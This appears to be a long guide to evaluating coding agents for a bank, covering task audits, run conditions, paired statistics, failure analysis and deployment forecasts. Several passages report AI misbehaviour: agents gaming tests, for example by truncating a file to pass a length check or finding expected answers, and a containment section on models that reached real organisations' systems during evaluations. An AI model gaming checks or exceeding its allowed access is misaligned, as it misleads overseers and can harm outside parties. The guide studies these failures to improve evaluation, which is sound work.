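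Using a model to find faulty tasks can remove the faults that block that model while leaving those that block only others. To find faults in SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, and a language model judged whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. This flagged 39 tasks that a review of the instructions, tests and reference patches had missed, but a fault that blocked only Gemini could have escaped the check. Opus 5 later scored 99.4% on the revised benchmark, the highest of 11 systems, but this doesn't show that the audit favoured it, since engineers reviewed every flag and GPT-5.6 Sol came sixth. The bank should audit with models that it won't be comparing, or at least with several model families, and have people make the final decision on every flag.

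### Removing tasks without bias

Audits often start with failed tasks, because failures are obvious things to investigate. But removing only the broken tasks that an agent failed can only raise its score. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead audited 4,487 attempts that had passed on five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an agent looked for requirements that the patch might violate and wrote tests for them. It kept a test only if the reference solution passed it, and a second agent rejected tests that were stricter than the request.

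Of the passing attempts, 34.4% failed at least one of the new tests, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one case, a compressed file had to be smaller than another, so the agent cut off the end of the file. This made the file useless, but it still passed because the official test compared only the lengths. The 34.4% depends on how strictly the agents interpreted the requests. Yao and colleagues audited only passing attempts, so the success rate could only fall.

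Suppose the bank's agent solves 16 of 40 rule-language tasks, or 40%. The bank audits the 24 failures, finds 8 broken tasks and removes them, which raises the score to 16/32, or 50%. It then audits the 16 passes and finds that weak tests accepted 4 wrong patches. With better tests, the score is 12/32, or 37.5%, below the original 40%. The bank also has to remove the controls for the 8 broken tasks, whatever the agent scored on them, and audit the remaining controls in the same way.

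It is best to decide which tasks are valid before any compared agent attempts them. The six checks don't need those agents' scores, and trial runs can use other agents. Some faults will still appear later, when an agent finds a correct solution that nobody anticipated. The reviewers should then judge the task from the request, the patch and the test results, without knowing which agent wrote the patch or how removing the task would affect the ranking. The bank should regrade every agent's patch if the reviewers change a test, and rerun every agent on the task if they change the request.

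The bank should publish the exclusions for each set separately, with the reason and date for each exclusion. Dan and colleagues report how many tasks they repaired and discarded for each type of fault, and that they left 45 flagged tasks unchanged because the flags were mistaken. If the bank can't publish the tasks themselves, it can still publish these counts and the shift gap before and after the exclusions.

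## Running the agents and computing the results

Once the tasks have passed their checks, the bank can run the agents. An agent's score depends on the conditions of the run, so the bank should fix those conditions in advance, use the same ones for the unfamiliar tasks and their matched controls, and publish them with the results.

### Two sets of conditions

The bank might want to know how the agent will do in its engineers' hands next month, and also whether the agent could handle the private rule language with the best possible setup. These questions need separate runs, for which the bank might choose:

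| Condition | Product as shipped | Best achievable performance |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version the bank licenses, at its default reasoning effort | The same version at its highest effort |
| Scaffold | The vendor's current release with the bank's standing instructions | A scaffold that engineers tuned on separate practice tasks |
| Documentation | The manual and rule files that developers have | The same, plus worked examples |
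| Web access | A package mirror only | A package mirror only |
| Tools | The interpreter and the in-house build tool | The same, plus a rule-file generator |
| Tokens | The product's default limit | Five times that limit |
| Time | One hour | Eight hours |
| Attempts | One | Five |
| Memory between tasks | None | Notes from the practice tasks |

A forecast should be based on tests of the shipped product, but a low score under one set of conditions doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, as with GPT-5.4 on the esoteric languages. If the bank's agent scores 40% as shipped and 70% with the best setup, improving the setup may be worth the money. If both scores are near 40%, the bank probably needs a different model.

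Jarmak also recommends recording the repository revision, tool permissions and grader version. If a provider doesn't offer a stable model version, the bank should record the test dates, because the model may change between runs.

The computing resources available to an agent also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes from brief spikes in memory use, and the change in score was within the noise. Beyond that, agents could use memory-intensive approaches, such as installing large packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

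A memory limit could therefore create a false shift gap if the unfamiliar tasks need more memory than their controls, for example because they compile several libraries. Anthropic advises guaranteeing each task a set amount of memory and killing it only at a higher limit. Its engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, though they haven't measured this carefully. The bank can guard against this variation by alternating controls and unfamiliar tasks throughout the day.

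Web access can distort the gap even more. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain compared scores on SWE-bench Pro with and without access to the web and the repository's history. The study comes from Cursor, which sells a coding agent. Without that access, Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. If the bank's controls came from public projects and its unfamiliar tasks from private code, open access could raise only the control scores. The bank should block access for tasks with published solutions, although engineers use the web at work and Jain accepts that open access can be a legitimate part of a test.

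### Containment

Limiting what an agent can reach also protects people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the connection open. For most of each run, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

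An agent that has been told it is isolated may still be able to reach real systems, so evaluators have to test the isolation themselves before the first run. They also have to tell the agent which systems are in scope and monitor the logs while it works. The bank's payment tasks involve no attacks, but an agent with a shell and a live password could still send real money. The test machines should therefore use fake payment services and hold no working credentials.

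Testing for the best achievable performance may require stricter containment than testing the shipped product. Anthropic runs security tests of this kind without the safeguards in its released products so it can measure what the underlying model can do, and it says this is safe only with proper containment.

The bank should record out-of-scope actions separately from success or failure. Suppose two agents each solve 24 of 40 tasks, but one of them contacts a system outside the test in three runs. The success rate doesn't show this difference, and marking those runs as failures would only make the agent look like a slightly weaker programmer. It's also worth recording whether the agent stopped once it had evidence that a system was real. In Anthropic's incidents, the newest model stopped and the oldest continued, although three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

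### Scoring runs that cheated

An agent can also cheat without leaving the test environment, for example by finding the expected answer. How the evaluator scores these runs can greatly change the result. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

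| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

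The rule for scoring cheating affects the shift gap whenever the agent cheats more often on one set of tasks than the other. Suppose the agent honestly solves 28 of 40 controls and cheats on 2 more, and honestly solves 18 of 40 unfamiliar tasks and cheats on 6 more. The gap is 25 percentage points if cheating counts as failure and 15 if it counts as success.

Counting a cheating run as a failure is a sensible default, since the agent hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the agent might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, so it is better to close the loophole and rerun every agent on the affected tasks and their controls. The bank should choose its rule before seeing the results and report the number of cheating runs, so that readers can apply a different rule. That number also depends on the conditions of the run. For example, Jain found more attempts to cheat when the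 prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

### Repeated runs

Jarmak gives an example of how misleading a single run can be. One configuration led another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks, largely because of a 0.300 advantage on one of them. After three runs per configuration, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task disappeared.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination of three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make a model deterministic. In one Django task at that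 setting, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one searched a single file and failed while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

With the typical variation observed between runs, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point difference takes about 36. These counts don't account for the variation that would come from choosing a different 500 tasks.

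Repeated runs support three different measures. If an agent solves a task in c of m runs, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then

- **pass@1** = c / m, the chance that a single attempt succeeds
- **pass@k** = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds
- **pass^k** = C(c, k) / C(m, k), the chance that all k attempts succeed.

For a task solved in three of five runs, pass@1 is 60%, pass@2 is 90% and pass^2 is 30%. The suite's score on each metric is the average over its tasks. In one configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%.

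A high pass@5 is useful only if someone can tell which of the five patches is right. The hidden tests identify the right one in the suite, but an engineer would have to review all five in the bank's untested code, so pass@1 is a better guide there. If the agent does the same kind of job every night without supervision, pass^k matters more.

Repeating runs can't fully replace adding tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. Running each task four times instead of once halves the variance of the overall score (the square of its standard error), but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The bank should average the runs for each task, then calculate the uncertainty across tasks. Treating five runs of 40 tasks as 200 independent results would make the confidence interval too narrow.

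If the agent keeps its files between tasks, the evaluator has to repeat complete sessions, with the tasks in a new random order each time. Suppose eight sessions of the same 40 tasks average 60%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The 95% interval for the mean is about ±5 points and applies only to those tasks. The two versions of a paired task should go in separate sessions, since solving one could reveal the solution to the other.

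### Intervals for matched pairs

Suppose the agent attempts 100 pairs and solves 60 controls and 50 unfamiliar tasks. It solves only the control in 15 pairs and only the unfamiliar version in 5. The other 80 pairs have the same result on both sides, so they contribute nothing to the 10-point gap. For n pairs, with b lost and c gained, the standard error is

√[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n = √(20 − 1) / 100 ≈ 4.4 points.

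The 95% interval is 1.96 times this on either side, or about ±8.5 points. If the bank ignored the pairing and treated 60% and 50% as scores from unrelated sets of tasks, the interval would be

1.96 · √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ ±13.7 points.

The paired interval, about 1.5 to 18.5 points, excludes zero, while the unpaired interval includes it. Pairing narrows the interval because an agent that solves a control is more likely to solve its partner, so subtracting one result from the other removes much of the variation due to their shared difficulty.

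McNemar's test, which Jarmak recommends for paired pass-or-fail results, uses only the 20 pairs in which the results differ. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen about 4% of the time. This is fairly weak evidence of a gap, and the bank was somewhat lucky to get it. With this much disagreement between the versions, the bank would need about 150 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap.

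### Tasks from the same repository

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent of one another, but tasks from one repository often succeed or fail together. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how strongly. It is 0 if tasks in the same repository are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always have the same result. With m tasks per repository, the variance of the average score increases by a factor called the design effect:

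design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If the bank has 200 tasks, ten from each of 20 repositories, and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 200 tasks then carry as much information as 200 / 2.8, or about 71, independent tasks. Taking two tasks from each of 100 repositories would reduce the design effect to 1.2 and give the equivalent of about 167 independent tasks.

The same adjustment applies to paired differences. If the 100 pairs above came from ten repositories, with ten pairs each, and their differences had a ρ of 0.2, the interval would widen from ±8.5 to about ±14.3 points and include zero. For groups of different sizes, Miller gives a formula that adds up the correlations directly. Applying this formula to DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, tripled the standard error.

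### Results by axis

The bank should report each axis separately before calculating any average. Suppose one agent loses 35 points in the rule language and 10 on each of the other four axes, while another loses 15 points on every axis. Both lose 15 points on average, but only the first has a serious problem with the rule language. The average also depends on how many tasks the bank built for each axis, and the bank chose those numbers for its own reasons.

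Testing five axes separately increases the risk of a false alarm. If there were no real gaps and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model scores, can correct for this with Holm's method. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60, only the first two gaps count as significant. The bank should run the correction over every axis it tested, including those with uninteresting results.

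### Combinations of axes

Unfamiliar conditions can do more damage together than separately. Here are invented success rates for 40 tasks in four versions:

| | Standard build tool | In-house build tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Python** | 75% | 65% |
| **Rule language** | 45% | 20% |

The rule language alone lowers the solve rate by 30 points, and the in-house tool alone lowers it by 10. If these losses added up, the agent would solve 35% of the tasks with both. It solves 20%, which is 15 points lower. Perhaps the agent can't distinguish errors caused by its rule file from errors caused by the build.

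The extra loss is hard to measure precisely. If we treat the four groups as independent, the interval is about ±28 points, though using the same tasks in all four versions would usually narrow it.

Five axes with two levels each give 32 combinations, so 40 tasks per combination would add up to 1,280. The alternative that needs the fewest tasks is to test each axis alone and then only the combinations that are common in the bank's work. The first combination to test would be the rule language with the in-house tool, since most of the bank's changes to rule files involve both.

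The bank could also use a fractional factorial design, which tests a chosen part of the grid. For example, it could keep the 16 combinations with an even number of unfamiliar conditions (none, two or four). Each axis is then unfamiliar in eight combinations and familiar in the other eight, so comparing the two halves estimates its average effect. With 20 tasks per combination, the design needs 320 tasks and gives intervals of about ±11 points for the effect of each axis and ±22 for the extra loss from any two together. These estimates assume that combinations of three or more axes add no effect beyond those of single axes and pairs. Some combinations may also be impossible to build. Jarmak thinks changing one factor at a time is usually enough to start with, which seems right for a suite of this size.

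### Finding out why runs failed

A trajectory, the record of an agent's actions and the results its tools returned, often shows what went wrong, which the scores don't show. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, sorted the actions in 143,209 trajectories into categories such as searching, reading, editing and testing. They compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold and had solve rates within one point of each other. Every pair differed clearly on at least two of six measures of how the agents worked, whereas two halves of one agent's runs did so only 6.4% of the time.

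Simple rules did the sorting, and they weren't perfect. They matched the consensus of six language models on the main type of action in 82.4% of a sample of 500, and on the type of file change in only 68.8%. Such counts are useful for finding runs to read, but they can't explain a failure on their own. The bank could sort its failures by the first thing that went wrong, since later mistakes often follow from it:

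| First problem | Evidence in the trajectory | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The machine killed the process or a service was down | Fix it and rerun under the same rule for controls |
| Search | The agent never opened the relevant file | Check whether the control has the same problem |
| Unfamiliar material | It used invalid syntax or misunderstood a rule in the manual | Count it as evidence for the expected difficulty |
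| Ordinary reasoning | It made the same mistake in the control | Don't blame the unfamiliar condition |
| Limits | It was still making progress when time or tokens ran out | Rerun both versions with a higher limit |
| Checking | It stopped without testing the change | See whether the task gave it a way to test |

Faulty tasks go back to the reviewers, under the exclusion rules that the bank set earlier.

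As with patch reviews, two people should independently classify a sample of runs before a model sorts the rest. The sample should include some successful runs, because an agent that cheats usually passes. Jain's automated auditor checked every trajectory without access to the run's pass or fail result. NIST, the US standards agency, built a similar tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

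The classification is most informative within pairs. Suppose the agent solved only the Python version in 16 of the 40 pairs. In 9 of those 16, it put conflicting rules in the wrong order, in 4 it ran out of tokens while reading the manual, and in 3 it never found the right file. Rule order looks like the main cause, but a trajectory shows only that the mistake came before the failure. To test this, the bank can add one sentence about rule order to the request and rerun all the pairs. If most of those 9 tasks now pass and the other results barely change, the explanation is probably right.

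## Judging what the scores say about deployment

Suppose the bank has its suite's results and wants to predict how many of next year's changes the agent will get right. It could use the agent's public benchmark score, or the suite's scores weighted to match the bank's work. Either way, the bank should record the prediction before the agent starts work and later compare it with the actual number.

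### Whether familiar scores predict unfamiliar ones

If agents with higher scores on familiar tasks also did better on unfamiliar ones, a company could choose an agent by its public score and skip building a suite. The June 2026 study of esoteric languages by Sharma and colleagues allows a rough check, because it covers six agents and lists each agent's SWE-bench Verified score beside its average across the four languages.

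The correlation between the agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified and on the esoteric languages is about 0.71. With only six agents, the 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97, so the true correlation could be anything from weakly negative to almost perfect. Kimi K2.5 is the main exception. It scored only 1.4 points below GPT-5.4 xhigh on SWE-bench Verified but came last on the esoteric languages. Without Kimi, the correlation rises to 0.88, but there is no good reason to leave it out, because a company choosing an agent would want to know about such an exception.

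The SWE-bench scores are also an unreliable basis for comparison. They come from the vendors, and their spread is barely wider than the variation Bjarnason and colleagues found between repeated runs of one configuration. The choice of familiar benchmark may also matter. The same calculation gives 0.86 for Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 0.42 for LiveCodeBench v6, but six agents are too few to tell which benchmark predicts best.

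*Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports a similar problem. It compares ten models' scores on short coding benchmarks, taken before the final stages of training, with their later performance as agents. Some benchmarks were informative about later performance, but a practitioner could not have known in advance which ones to use.

There is better evidence from image classification that scores on familiar data predict scores on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) compared a wide range of models on familiar and shifted images, including satellite and wildlife photographs. Accuracy on the familiar images strongly predicted accuracy on the shifted ones, across different architectures and amounts of training. The relationship was weaker for some artificial distortions and for a set of tissue images. These results are a good reason to look for the same pattern among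 coding agents, but classifying a picture is a much narrower task than working in a repository, where one agent may write a code generator and another may not.

Even a perfect correlation would only help the bank rank agents. If every agent scored exactly half as much on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones, the correlation would be 1, and the public score would still be twice what the bank should expect on unfamiliar work.

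### Weighting scores by workload

The bank can forecast more directly from its own suite. It first divides its work into strata, which are groups that don't overlap and together cover everything. Suppose one team assigns each change to the first group that fits, in this order: rule language, untested code, the in-house build tool, and everything else. A change to an untested rule file then counts only once, under rule language.

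| Stratum | Share of the team's changes | Agent's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar code | 50% | 80% | 40.00 |
| Rule language | 10% | 40% | 4.00 |
| Untested code | 25% | 50% | 12.50 |
| In-house build tool | 15% | 55% | 8.25 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **64.75%** |

If wₛ is a stratum's share of the work and pₛ is the agent's score on it, the forecast is

forecast = Σ wₛ pₛ.

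The unweighted average of the four scores is 56.25%, which would be too low because half of the team's work is familiar.

With 40 independent tasks in each stratum, the 95% interval for the forecast is about ±8 points. Familiar code contributes 63% of the variance because its weight is large. A team that wants a more precise forecast should therefore add familiar tasks first, even though they are the least informative about unfamiliar work.

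This method assumes that, within each stratum, the agent does as well on the team's work as on the suite's tasks, and that the suite doesn't omit an important stratum.

The first assumption can easily fail in a suite that varies one condition at a time. The rule-language tasks might come with tests and a standard build tool, while most of the team's real changes to rule files have neither. If the agent solves 20% of those real changes instead of 40%, the forecast falls by only 2 points, because rule files are a tenth of the work. If its solve rate on familiar code were 10 points lower than assumed, the forecast would fall by 5 points.

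If the suite is missing a stratum, the team can at least calculate how much that might matter. Suppose a fifth of next year's changes will be of a kind the suite never tested. The agent could fail or solve all of them, so its overall success rate could be anywhere from 51.8% to 71.8%, even if the other scores are exactly right.

The shares can also change because of the agent. If developers notice that it does badly on rule files and stop giving it those tasks, that stratum might shrink from 10% to 2% of the agent's work. The agent's success rate would then rise to about 67%, even though the agent hasn't improved. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that this kind of adaptation can make an offline ranking of two models disagree with a live experiment. It also describes how broad categories can hide the change. The share of "bug fixes" might stay the same while developers start fixing the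 hard ones themselves.

### When the workspace changes during a task

A suite usually freezes the repository while the agent works. At the bank, a colleague may edit the same file, or the agent's login may expire halfway through. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of such changes by comparing unusually well-matched runs. An agent starts a task normally, and after a set number of actions the harness saves its files, history and tools, then restores that state twice. The agent continues once with nothing changed (the clean continuation) and once with a change relevant to the task (the shifted continuation). The clean continuation shows whether the agent could have finished from that point without the change.

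The 120 scenarios cover 12 kinds of change, with ten scenarios for each kind and interruptions at nine points in each scenario. Ignoring the change could spoil the result, but the agent could always recover with its own tools. All 17 systems did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra fell from 67.35% to 24.79%, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62.01% to 18.33%.

A model's success rate in clean continuations poorly predicted what share of those successes it would repeat in shifted continuations. Kimi K2.6 succeeded in only 20.5% of clean continuations but repeated 34.6% of those successes in the shifted ones, compared with 30.2% for Astra.

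Ordinary tests can miss these failures. In one Django scenario, a collaborator added an interface that controls when database changes can be combined. GPT-5.6 Sol used the interface at first, then removed it while fixing the original bug, and all 39 of the original tests still passed.

Some of the measured drop comes from stricter grading, because shifted continuations have to pass recovery and freshness checks that don't apply to clean ones. In a scikit-learn scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the original task checks but failed partly because it didn't recheck the updated evidence after its final edits. No system had any paired successes in scenarios with invalid tools or sessions, or in those with outdated evidence. A reference solution passed every scenario, so success was possible, but overly strict checks could also produce zeros for every system.

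The 120 scenarios start from only 23 tasks, and the main results have no confidence intervals. Each kind of change has equal weight, even if it is rare in practice, so 24.79% is not a forecast for any particular workplace. If such changes occurred in 5% of the bank's tasks and the agent failed all of those tasks, the 64.75% forecast would fall by only about 3 points. The bank can estimate how common these changes are by checking how often other people edit the relevant files while a ticket is open.

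The scaffold can help a little. Huang and colleagues tried notifying five systems of the change, showing them the current state and removing the earlier conversation. Together, these steps raised paired success by 6 to 9 points, but no system got above 17.6%.

### Differences between repositories

Two repositories in the same stratum can favour different agents. In *ISO-Bench*, Nangia, Mishra and colleagues (2026) asked agents to speed up vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models for many users at once. An agent succeeded if its patch was about as fast as the human expert's or faster, and a model judged that the patch addressed the right bottleneck.

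| Agent and model | vLLM (39 tasks) | SGLang (15 tasks) | All 54 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.2% | 26.7% | 40.7% |
| TRAE, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 80.0% | 42.6% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5 | 20.5% | 80.0% | 37.0% |
| TRAE, GPT-5 | 17.9% | 86.7% | 37.0% |

The best and worst agents on vLLM swapped ranks on SGLang, which the combined scores in the last column don't show. The scaffold also mattered, since Claude Code and TRAE ran the same Claude model with very different results.

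The ranking of the two agents reverses even on speed alone, without the model judge, which nobody has checked against human reviewers. Claude Code beat TRAE with GPT-5 by 56.4% to 20.5% on vLLM and lost by 46.7% to 86.7% on SGLang. The models are old and the tasks are public, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. Two codebases are also too few to show which features of a repository favour which agent. But the reversal does show that a bank should be careful about choosing an agent from results on one repository, even for the same kind of work.

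Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied a much larger sample of public repositories, mainly measuring resolution latency, the time between opening a pull request and merging or closing it. Differences between repositories accounted for about 40% of the variation in latency (95% interval 24% to 52%, 392 repositories), after adjusting for the change, the agent, and the repository's size, age and other visible attributes. The estimate falls to 31% without one influential repository.

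Repositories also differed more in how they handled agents' pull requests than people's. Across 280 repositories with enough pull requests from both, the variance was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people. Russo could not identify the cause. Most repositories in the main sample had pull requests from only one agent, so some of the difference may reflect which agent each project used.

How quickly a project handles a pull request is a poor measure of whether the patch is correct. A project may merge one quickly because the patch is good or because nobody read it, and may close one quickly because the patch is obviously bad. More than half of the merged agent pull requests in Russo's data were merged within six minutes. The study is therefore good evidence that the receiving repository matters to what happens to an agent's work, but it provides little evidence about whether the work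 was correct.

### Testing the forecast in a pilot

The bank can test its forecast by giving the agent real work for a few months. It should freeze the forecast first, so that nobody can adjust the weights to fit the results. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes this approach for conversational assistants, in which developers froze an offline evaluator and then checked its predictions against later live experiments.

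The forecast also has to predict the outcome the pilot measures. The suite's hidden tests check whether a patch works, while the pilot mostly records whether an engineer accepts it. METR (2026) found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after adjusting for noise in their decisions. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches for the study. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't revise their patches after feedback, so the share may differ for a current agent working with an engineer. The bank should have its own engineers review a sample of the suite's passing patches.

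Suppose they have done so, and the four scores in the earlier example count only patches that the engineers would merge. The team then assigns the agent 200 real changes:

| Stratum | Assigned | Forecast to be accepted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar code | 100 | 80 | 78 |
| Rule language | 20 | 8 | 7 |
| Untested code | 50 | 25 | 11 |
| In-house build tool | 30 | 16.5 | 17 |
| **Total** | **200** | **129.5** | **113** |

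In untested code, the acceptance rate is 22%, which is 28 points below the forecast of 50%. The 95% interval for this shortfall is roughly 9 to 47 points, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the four comparisons. The team could miss this by looking only at the overall rate, which is 56.5%. That is about 8 points below the forecast and within the combined uncertainty of the suite and the pilot.

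The team should read the rejected patches before changing the suite. If most of them involve functions that read from a live database and no suite task does, such tasks are worth adding. If reviewers rejected working patches because they were hard to maintain, the suite needs better review criteria. If the agent's performance doesn't drop along an axis in either the suite or the pilot, that axis can have fewer tasks next time. Because the pilot's results shaped the revised suite, the team needs to test the new forecast on work that wasn't in the pilot.

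Besides tracking acceptance, the team should count how many accepted changes it later reverts and how many defects engineers trace to them. Every change needs the same follow-up period, say 90 days, because a patch from the last week has had little time to fail. Human changes in the same repositories give a useful comparison. Russo proposes that a fixed local trial predicts later reversions, rework and abandoned changes better than a benchmark score does. This is plausible, but he presents it as an untested hypothesis.

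Whether a suite appears to predict deployment results can depend on the outcome chosen. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) ranks code-review tools on 50 pull requests with expert labels and, separately, on how developers responded in more than 500,000 real ones. The two rankings agreed fairly well on precision (the share of a tool's comments that were worthwhile), with a correlation of 0.69, but the correlation was −0.05 on F1, which also counts missed problems. An offline score can also rise for the wrong reason. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), models with higher scores on one set of tests showed users more suggestions, and users dismissed more of them.

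### How people bias the results

Reviewers partly judge a patch by who sent it. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,262 performance fixes that agents proposed in public repositories. Acceptance rose with the agent's track record in the repository, from 31–37% to 70%, and also with the repository's previous merge rate for agents' other pull requests. Better agents may earn better track records, but the researchers found no such relationship between acceptance and the coded content of the fix, its tests or its measurements.

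They then reran 30 merged fixes that included a change to a test. Only 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 had no significant benefit or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. These results show that acceptance can greatly overstate how well patches work, although the 30 were not a random sample of merged fixes.

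Reversions and reported defects show only the mistakes that somebody notices. A patch that lets one customer read another's receipts may stay in place for years. The bank should therefore retest a random sample of accepted patches with the security and concurrency checks from its suite, and have a second engineer review some patches without knowing whether an agent wrote them.

Developers bias the results before any review by choosing which tasks to give the agent. If they give it only easy tickets, its acceptance rate will be higher than it would be across the whole workload, and if they use it only when they are stuck, the rate will be lower. The records will also miss attempts that developers threw away, as SWE-chat's logs do.

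The simplest remedy is to draw tickets at random from each stratum, assign them to the agent before anyone judges how suitable they are, and count every assignment. An abandoned attempt then counts as a failure. When engineers finish the agent's patch, the bank should record how much of it they rewrote. For changes that could send real money to the wrong place, the agent can work on a copy while an engineer makes the real change. The bank then gets evidence about dangerous work without merging the agent's attempt.

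### When unfamiliar tasks become familiar

A task can become familiar when someone publishes it, trains on saved sessions, or tunes the scaffold on it. A new tool can have a similar effect. Once the bank's developers have a good rule-file generator, for example, the agent may no longer need to write the rule language directly.

The bank should check for the following changes whenever it considers a new model or scaffold:

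- **Exposure.** The task's record shows that it was public before the model's training cutoff, or the agent reproduces details of the solution that it could not have found during the run.
- **Saturation.** Every agent under comparison solves the task in nearly every run, for two model generations in a row.
- **A vanished gap.** Agents now do as well on an axis as on its controls. A few new tasks can show whether they have learned to handle the condition or only the old tasks.
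- **Changed work.** The bank drops a language or build tool, or a stratum's share moves by more than, say, 10 points.

Exposure is a reason to replace a task in any suite, but saturation is a reason mainly in suites that compare agents or measure transfer. A suite used to forecast performance at the bank should include easy tasks in the same proportion as the bank's work does, because removing them would make the agent look worse than it is.

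A leaderboard can hide saturation, because different agents may solve different tasks. Chen and colleagues compared ten public submissions on each of 450 performance tasks with reliable reference patches. At least one submission matched or beat the reference on 85.3% of them. A single agent may not be able to do all of these, but the bank should look at results task by task when deciding which tasks to replace.

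Replacing tasks breaks the comparison with earlier scores, so the bank needs to run some of the same agents on both versions. One of them should be an open-weight model whose training ended before anyone published the old tasks. Its weights don't change, so the bank can rerun it under the same conditions years later. Suppose the results are:

| | Old tasks | New tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
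| **Older open-weight model** | 40% | 36% | 4 points |
| **Current agent** | 72% | 60% | 12 points |

The older model has seen neither set, so its 4-point drop suggests that the new tasks are slightly harder. The current agent drops 12 points, perhaps losing the extra 8 because it has seen some of the old tasks. Without the older model, the bank might attribute all 12 points to exposure. The two models could also respond differently to the harder tasks, so using several older models is better than using one.

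These differences are hard to measure with small suites. With 40 tasks in each version, the interval for each difference would extend more than 20 points either way. The bank can reduce the problem by replacing perhaps a quarter of the tasks at a time and keeping the unexposed tasks in both versions. Results on the shared tasks remain directly comparable, and the bank can report them separately from the score on the full new version.
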